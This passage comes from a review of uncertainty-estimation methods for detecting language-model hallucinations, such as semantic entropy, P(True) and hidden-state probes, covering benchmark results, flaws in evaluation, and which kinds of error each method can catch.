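Ou and colleagues repeated the tests after prompting the Qwen and Llama models to reason in writing before answering. On GSM8K with Qwen3 1.7B, AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.884 for the degree score and from 0.473 to 0.708 for sequence probability. The prompt changed the answers as well as the scores, since this model almost never solved the problems without reasoning.

Across the experiments, written reasoning improved the measures of ranking by an average of 16% for methods that compare several answers and 10% for methods that use one. Ou and colleagues think reasoning gives the first group more to compare. On HumanEval, however, it made the results slightly worse.

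Two methods designed for written reasoning, CoT-UQ and Topo-UQ, did not show the expected benefit. On TriviaQA with Qwen3 1.7B, four versions of CoT-UQ and one of Topo-UQ had AUROCs between 0.437 and 0.545, while the eigenvalue score reached 0.844.

#### Larger models

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three methods that need only one answer per question. It tests them on MMLU-Pro, a challenging test of reasoning and knowledge, using 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, including some in reasoning modes. The doubt expressed in a model's wording consistently predicted errors better than token probabilities or a confidence number stated by the model. Wording and stated numbers are both forms of verbalised confidence, so this is another case where methods in the same category performed very differently.

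Model size, training after the initial stage, reasoning ability and *quantisation* (storing the model's parameters with less precision) all affected the results. More accurate models did not necessarily have more reliable uncertainty scores. The models gave better uncertainty estimates on reasoning questions than on questions that mainly required knowledge. The study did not compare these methods with repeated sampling or trained classifiers.

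None of these comparisons includes the leading models of late 2026, so the rankings may not hold for them. Most of the detailed figures come from models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and even GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024.

### Which axis explains the most?

None of these benchmarks varies one axis while keeping all the others fixed, so any answer is tentative. Vashurin and colleagues' results at least show how much methods differ within each category. The table gives the lowest and highest PRR:

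| Category | Outputs of 1–2 characters | Outputs of 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Information-based | 0.05 to 0.71 | −0.15 to 0.36 |
| Sample diversity | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.17 to 0.64 |
| Density-based | −0.10 to 0.63 | −0.14 to 0.10 |
| Reflexive, P(True) only | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Sampling is the most useful category label here, because every method that compares several answers did better than random at both lengths. But a method in this category can still do poorly. On the longest outputs, the degree score had a PRR of 0.63 when it measured similarity by entailment, but only 0.20 when it counted answers as similar unless they contradicted each other. The second version may count answers about different facts as agreeing.

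**Access** by itself is a weak predictor of which methods work. In Kang and colleagues' test with Llama on TriviaQA, the three methods that read internal states had AUROCs of 0.523, 0.711 and 0.850, while Eccentricity reached 0.809 using only text. Liang and colleagues also found that internal signals added little beyond the meanings of sampled answers.

Labels seem to matter more than access to the model. Liang and colleagues also compared their trained classifiers with an established method at each of their four points of measurement, and no established method did better than the corresponding classifier. Semantic entropy came close, while a simplified version of RAUQ, which read only one attention head per layer, was furthest behind. The classifiers had an advantage at the three earlier points because they also received information about the sampled answers. Labels are less useful when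 the questions differ from those in the training data, as the biographies may show.

**Output length, task and model** can change which of two methods performs better. No category label consistently had so large an effect. Sequence probability beat the degree score on the shortest outputs but lost badly to it on the longest. P(True) beat the degree score with Qwen3 4B but was worse than chance with Llama 3.2 3B. Most taxonomies of methods don't describe any of these conditions.

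Vashurin and colleagues recommend token probabilities for short answers and repeated sampling for long ones. On short answers, token probabilities often do about as well as repeated sampling and need much less computation. If a service returns only text, the results for GPT-4o mini suggest trying verbalised confidence on multiple-choice questions and comparing repeated answers on open ones. Because results vary so much between models, a small test on a developer's own questions is a better guide than a method's position in a published ranking.

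### Problems with the comparisons

#### Deciding which answers are correct

Researchers have to decide which answers count as correct before they can calculate AUROC. Liang and colleagues, citing two 2025 papers by Janiak and colleagues and by Santilli and colleagues, point out that studies often don't state their criterion for correctness. One study may require an exact match while another accepts any answer with the same meaning, yet readers compare their results as if they measured the same thing.

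Many studies use *ROUGE-L*, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It calculates what share of each text this series makes up and combines the two shares into one score. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra is the capital of Australia":

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" | No | 0.92 |
| "It's Canberra" | Yes | 0.25 |

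A study that counted answers scoring above 0.3 as correct would mislabel both. It would then penalize a method that rightly trusted the second answer.

The choice of quality measure can change which method performs best. On news summaries, Vashurin and colleagues found that conditional PMI was far better than every other method when they measured quality with ROUGE-L, but not when they used AlignScore. On translations, methods that compare answers by entailment performed best under AlignScore, but no method was clearly best under COMET, a measure designed for translation.

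Vashurin and colleagues recommend AlignScore because it agrees better with human ratings, but it may be biased too. For question answering, they use it to check whether the model's answer supports the reference answer, which is close to what an entailment classifier does. A method that uses such a classifier might share some of AlignScore's mistakes and so look better than it is.

Another remedy is to have a language model judge correctness. Kang and colleagues warn that this requires more computation and can introduce the judge's biases. In the biography test, Vashurin and colleagues used GPT-4 to label claims and compared a sample of its labels with human annotators' labels. GPT-4 labeled 98% of the English claims correctly but only 89% of the Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. Differences of a few points between methods in those three languages therefore mean little.

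#### Length bias

Answer length can make a method look good even if the method detects no errors. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra" has a ROUGE-L of 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which is also correct, has only 0.29 because of the extra words. The longer answer also tends to have a lower sequence probability. With a threshold of 0.3, the study would mark the longer answer wrong and credit sequence probability with detecting an error.

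The remedy is a measure of correctness that does not penalise extra words. Vashurin and colleagues set up AlignScore so that an answer with an added explanation can still get a high score. Researchers can also report results separately for short and long outputs, or include length itself as a baseline, since a method adds little if it barely beats a rule that treats longer answers as less reliable.

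#### Arbitrary thresholds

AUROC needs yes-or-no labels, so researchers who start from a graded measure have to choose a cut-off, and that choice can change the result. Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and a method gives them uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The AUROC is 0.75 if answers with a quality above 0.5 count as correct, but 1 if the cut-off is 0.3.

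Vashurin and colleagues describe the thresholds in the literature as quite arbitrary and say they make results from different papers incomparable. They prefer PRR because it can use graded quality scores directly, without a threshold. PRR still depends on the quality measure, though, so it does not solve the problem of word overlap.

#### Missing baselines and borrowed text

A new method can also look better than it is if it isn't compared with a strong, simple alternative. Vashurin and colleagues say that many studies compare new methods with entropy-based scores but not with sequence probability, which often does better on short outputs.

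Vashurin and colleagues also criticise experiments in which one model writes the text and another supplies the probabilities. Manakul and colleagues, for example, collected human labels for passages by GPT-3 and used a second model's probabilities to score them. The second model might never have written those words, so its probabilities are weak evidence of how well it can judge its own output. Vashurin and colleagues instead let each model write its own text and use GPT-4 to label it.

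#### Correctness as the only target

Kang and colleagues point out that comparing uncertainty with correctness mainly tests *epistemic* uncertainty. For example, a model may happen to answer the unclear question about the first Harry Potter film with the date in the answer key. A high uncertainty score would reflect the question's real ambiguity, but it would count against the method under AUROC and PRR because the answer was marked correct.

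## Which kinds of hallucination can uncertainty reveal?

Uncertainty scores are best at detecting wrong answers that change from one sample to the next, and much worse at detecting errors that a model repeats with confidence. Researchers have less often tested them on answers that depart from a supplied document, contradict themselves or ignore an instruction.

### From missing knowledge to uncertain answers

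The argument for using uncertainty to find hallucinations is that a model that lacks a fact guesses instead of answering "I don't know", and its guesses vary, so a score that measures variation is high. Kang and colleagues cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) for the claim about guessing.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Three different answers have a semantic entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, the maximum for three samples, so a detector that uses semantic entropy would flag them.

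Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They turn the resulting model into a classifier that has to separate valid statements from errors in an equal mixture of the two, and they prove that:

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and possible errors, and δ measures the model's miscalibration. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the classifier misjudges 30% of statements and the model is well calibrated, the model generates errors nearly 60% of the time. A related result for facts that follow no pattern is that the hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that occur only once in the training data.

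Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests don't reward that answer. If a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

A model's guesses do not always vary. A well-calibrated model with no information about a birthday should spread its probability over many dates, but later training can concentrate that probability on one answer. In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave ten identical outputs, which have zero semantic entropy, for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

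The argument can also fail in the other direction, because correct answers can vary too. A question may have several good answers, or the samples may differ in detail, as when one gives the year of BSkyB's launch and another gives the exact date. A system that withholds uncertain answers would then withhold good ones.

### Answers that change from sample to sample

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find confabulations, meaning wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They exclude common misconceptions learned from training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. These errors can look like confabulations to a user, but Farquhar and colleagues think they have different causes and need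 different remedies.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the method on five sets of questions and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It left out the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wording and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states.

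These figures include every wrong answer, even errors that semantic entropy was not designed to find, so they probably understate how well it detects confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues also infer that confabulations make up much of the total, because the classifier could in principle detect other errors but still scored lower than semantic entropy. That inference is weak, since their classifier was simple and may have missed errors a better one would find.

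Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer *self-consistent* if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and *inconsistent* otherwise. They built one test set for each kind of error, with equal numbers of wrong answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ.

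| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the same set, with a second model's hidden states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

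Every method detected inconsistent errors better than chance, which is good evidence for the argument from guessing. However, a high uncertainty score does not identify the cause of an error. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that semantic entropy cannot distinguish a gap in knowledge from poor calibration or from a failure to route information through the model.

#### Two meanings of "confabulation"

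*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses the word for a confident error that no rewording corrects. The two meanings overlap because an error can persist while the wrong answer keeps changing. If no rewording produced Kalai's real birthday or an admission of doubt, the three wrong dates would be confabulations in both senses. The answers about sotorasib are a confabulation only in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because some of them are correct.

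This overlap may explain why seven uncertainty-based detectors tested in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* missed surprisingly similar shares of persistent and correctable errors. With Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the detectors missed 34.2% of the persistent errors, which no rewording corrected, and 35.6% of the errors that some rewording corrected. Many of the persistent errors may have been guesses that varied.

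When the researchers labelled the errors again with an added instruction that let the models say "I don't know", persistent confident errors fell from 36% to 4% of all errors. In the remaining cases, the models kept giving a wrong answer even though they were allowed to decline. The detectors missed 50.4% of these errors on average, but the miss rate varied so much between detectors (a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points) that the average is a poor guide to any single method.

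The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model expressed doubt under at least one condition. A test that counts every wrong answer as a hallucination can therefore overstate how useful a detector is, because it gives credit for finding errors that the model might already have warned the user about.

### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy's poor results on self-consistent errors follow almost directly from how those errors are defined. If all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower. A score based only on agreement among those same samples therefore could not have an AUROC above 0.5. The results for the other methods are more informative, because the definition doesn't require them to fail. Detection based on the answer's probability was often close to chance, and P(True) was usually somewhat better. Probes did best,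 but they also lost accuracy on these errors, which suggests that self-consistent errors resemble correct answers even in the hidden states.

The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the temperature and the number of samples. Raising either would produce disagreement in some of these cases, and those errors would then count as inconsistent.

Self-consistent errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A detector that compares samples would therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

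Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data, such as the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, or from biases introduced by later training. They tested neither cause, so self-consistent errors can't be assumed to be learned misconceptions. The evidence on misconceptions themselves is indirect. For example, ChatGPT's confidence was poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

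#### Asking a second model

Different models tend to repeat different errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues therefore give the answer to a second model, called the verifier, and train another probe on its hidden states. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × score from the original model + λ × score from the verifier

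λ is chosen using answers already marked right or wrong. With Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a verifier from another family, Llama 3.1 70B, raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, so the final score did not use the original model's hidden states.

Using a larger model as a verifier helps catch errors, but it weakens the link between hallucination and a model's own uncertainty. When λ is 1, the score depends only on how the verifier processes the answer. The method also requires white-box access to the verifier, which a developer could get by using an open model.

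### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model can answer a question correctly in one prompt and give a confident wrong answer in another, so confident errors don't always come from missing knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) produced such errors by introducing questions with a child's request for help or with a story about two students that contained deliberate spelling mistakes. In 10% to 40% of the errors on questions the model could answer, its certainty was above the threshold, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

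Those prompts were unusual, so Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with more ordinary ones in *HACK*. They first asked each question six times and counted a model as knowing the answer if it was correct all six times. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each met this standard on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions.

They then changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers. Across prompts and models, such changes produced errors on about 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions that a model could answer, and on 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions.

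Simhi and colleagues classified errors as certain or uncertain using token probability, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors still counted as certain. If a model errs on 5% of the questions it can answer, and 20% of those errors are certain, then certain errors affect only 1% of these questions, but an uncertainty threshold would miss all of these errors.

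In the same tests, many correct answers had low certainty. Lowering the certainty threshold to accept more of them would also increase the number of confident errors accepted.

Simhi and colleagues checked their test of knowledge by *steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal states to push it towards truthful answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has them. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions a model had answered correctly six times, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had never answered correctly. This difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left most of both uncorrected.

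Rewording a question should expose some confident errors, since the model can answer the same question correctly under another prompt. But confident errors recur across prompts more than other errors do. On Natural Questions, two prompts shared 13% to 27% of the errors that semantic entropy marked as certain, compared with 4% to 10% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

Simhi and colleagues also compared ways to make a model abstain. Methods based on sampling and entropy did well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors. This is partly because the test selects errors that already look certain, although the selection and the abstention methods did not use identical scores. Prompts, including one that asked the model to reflect on its answer, did worst. Probes did better, especially after the researchers increased the share of confident errors in the training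 examples to 65%, but many confident errors still remained.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* similarly found that methods that use a model's internal states detected persistent errors better than methods that use its expressed doubt. The comparison is tentative because one group had only four methods and the other only two, with one method in both.

### Answers that depart from a supplied document

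Suppose a user supplies the passage about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes and asks who shared the Physics prize with her, which the passage does not say. A model answers "Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel" in all ten samples, so its semantic entropy is zero.

The low uncertainty score is right if the developer wants true answers, but it misses a hallucination if the developer wants only answers that the passage supports. A better estimate of the model's confidence would not help, because the model has good reason to be confident in the names, even though the passage does not contain them. A model can also be uncertain about an answer that the passage fully supports, as when it hesitates between Kraków, the city in the passage, and Warsaw, the true birthplace.

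Liang and colleagues list four *targets*, which are properties that researchers can use to judge an uncertainty score. They treat correctness and *grounding*, their term for support by a document, as separate targets. The table shows how many of the 17 earlier surveys, benchmarks and position papers they mark as covering each target, and how many of the 159 method papers they survey use it. Some papers have more than one target.

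| Target | What the score should reveal | Earlier works | Method papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the answer is right | 16 | 146 |
| Grounding | Whether the supplied text supports the answer, and whether the model used it | 3 | 11 |
| Underspecification | Whether the question is ambiguous, unanswerable or unlike the training data | 6 | 3 |
| Faithful expression | Whether the model's own signals agree, such as its stated confidence and the consistency of its answers | 0 | 6 |

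Liang and colleagues call the last target "faithfulness", although most hallucination surveys use that word for something closer to grounding. The three earlier works that cover grounding are a survey by Kang and colleagues, a survey by Geng and colleagues, and a study of risk identification by a different Huang and colleagues.

All 11 methods tested on grounding need white-box access. Ten of them, including Lookback Lens and RAUQ, use attention or other updates inside the model. The other, *RAGLens* (2026), uses hidden states and is for systems that retrieve documents before answering. Liang and colleagues record what each method was tested on, but their tables do not compare detection scores. *Feature-Gaps* is also for questions about a supplied text, but their tables list correctness as its only target. Liang and colleagues note that most studies of grounding check only whether the text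 supports the answer, even if the method could in principle trace whether the model used the text.

Uncertainty may reveal contradictions of the user's text more easily than true additions to it, at least when the model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word "DEEPSEEK" contains. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct number is 1. They call this an intrinsic hallucination because the prompt contains the evidence. The variation between answers would raise semantic entropy, but one example does not show how often this happens.

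### Self-contradictions and ignored instructions

Methods that compare final answers can miss a contradiction in the reasoning. A model may calculate that 3 apples remain and then continue with 6, yet every sample may end with the same number. SelfCheckGPT examines individual sentences, but it compares them with other samples, not with the rest of the same answer. Results on mathematics problems usually show whether a score predicts a wrong final answer, so they do not establish whether it can detect these contradictions.

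*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some direct evidence about logical errors. It treats a model's internal activity as signals on a network and measures properties such as smoothness. Logical errors moved these measurements outside the normal range for factual output. Semantic errors mostly left them within that range, and swapping one entity for another had an intermediate effect. The figures show only three runs per model, so the result needs a larger test.

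Uncertainty scores probably also miss ignored instructions. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers "Paris" every time, the samples agree and the answer is true. The score would rise only if some samples contained a translation. None of Liang and colleagues' four targets covers whether the output does what the user requested.

### Long answers and agents

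Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on claims from biographies written by GPT-4. It had a higher AUROC than both P(True) and asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but P(True) gave slightly better accuracy once the system rejected more than 20% of the claims.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), which studies how hallucinations snowball, uses another version of semantic entropy. This version samples 25 answers to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The score is the entropy over these three groups.

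This version can miss a false claim that is an outlier. If all 25 answers contradict the claim, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if they all supported it. Averaging support for the claim, as SelfCheckGPT does, would give a false outlier a high hallucination score. As with SelfCheckGPT's prompt version, a true but minor detail can also look doubtful. If 5 answers mention it and 20 leave it out, the entropy is 0.50 nats.

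Researchers often use uncertainty to decide what an agent should do next. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use it to choose when to call a tool or look for more information. For this purpose, the score only needs to show when another step is worth taking, not identify a particular kind of hallucination. Liang and colleagues also list two methods for systems of several agents, *UProp* and *SAUP*, both with correctness as their only target. They leave open how uncertainty spreads from one of an agent's steps to the next.

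### Matching kinds of hallucination with methods

The table below summarises the evidence. "Supported" means the methods detected this kind of error clearly better than chance or still performed well on it in a comparison. "Contradicted" means they performed close to chance or much worse than on other errors. "Untested" means no study in the table tested the combination, though others may have. Most of the results in the first three rows come from short factual questions and models with no more than 14 billion parameters.

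| Kind of hallucination | Token probabilities | Comparing repeated answers | Asking the model | Hidden states or attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications that vary between samples | Supported: Tan and colleagues | Supported: Farquhar and colleagues; Tan and colleagues | Supported: Tan and colleagues | Supported: Tan and colleagues |
| Errors repeated in every sample, possibly including learned misconceptions | Contradicted: Tan and colleagues | Contradicted: Tan and colleagues | Weakly supported: Tan and colleagues | Supported, but with lower scores: Tan and colleagues |
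| Confident errors despite knowledge | Contradicted: Simhi and colleagues | Contradicted: Simhi and colleagues | Contradicted for a prompt to reflect: Simhi and colleagues | Supported for trained probes: Simhi and colleagues |
| Departures from a supplied document | Untested, except in combination with attention | Untested | Untested | Tested in 11 papers, without a common comparison: Liang and colleagues |
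| Self-contradictions and other logical errors | Untested | Untested | Untested | Weakly supported: *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* |
| Ignored instructions | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
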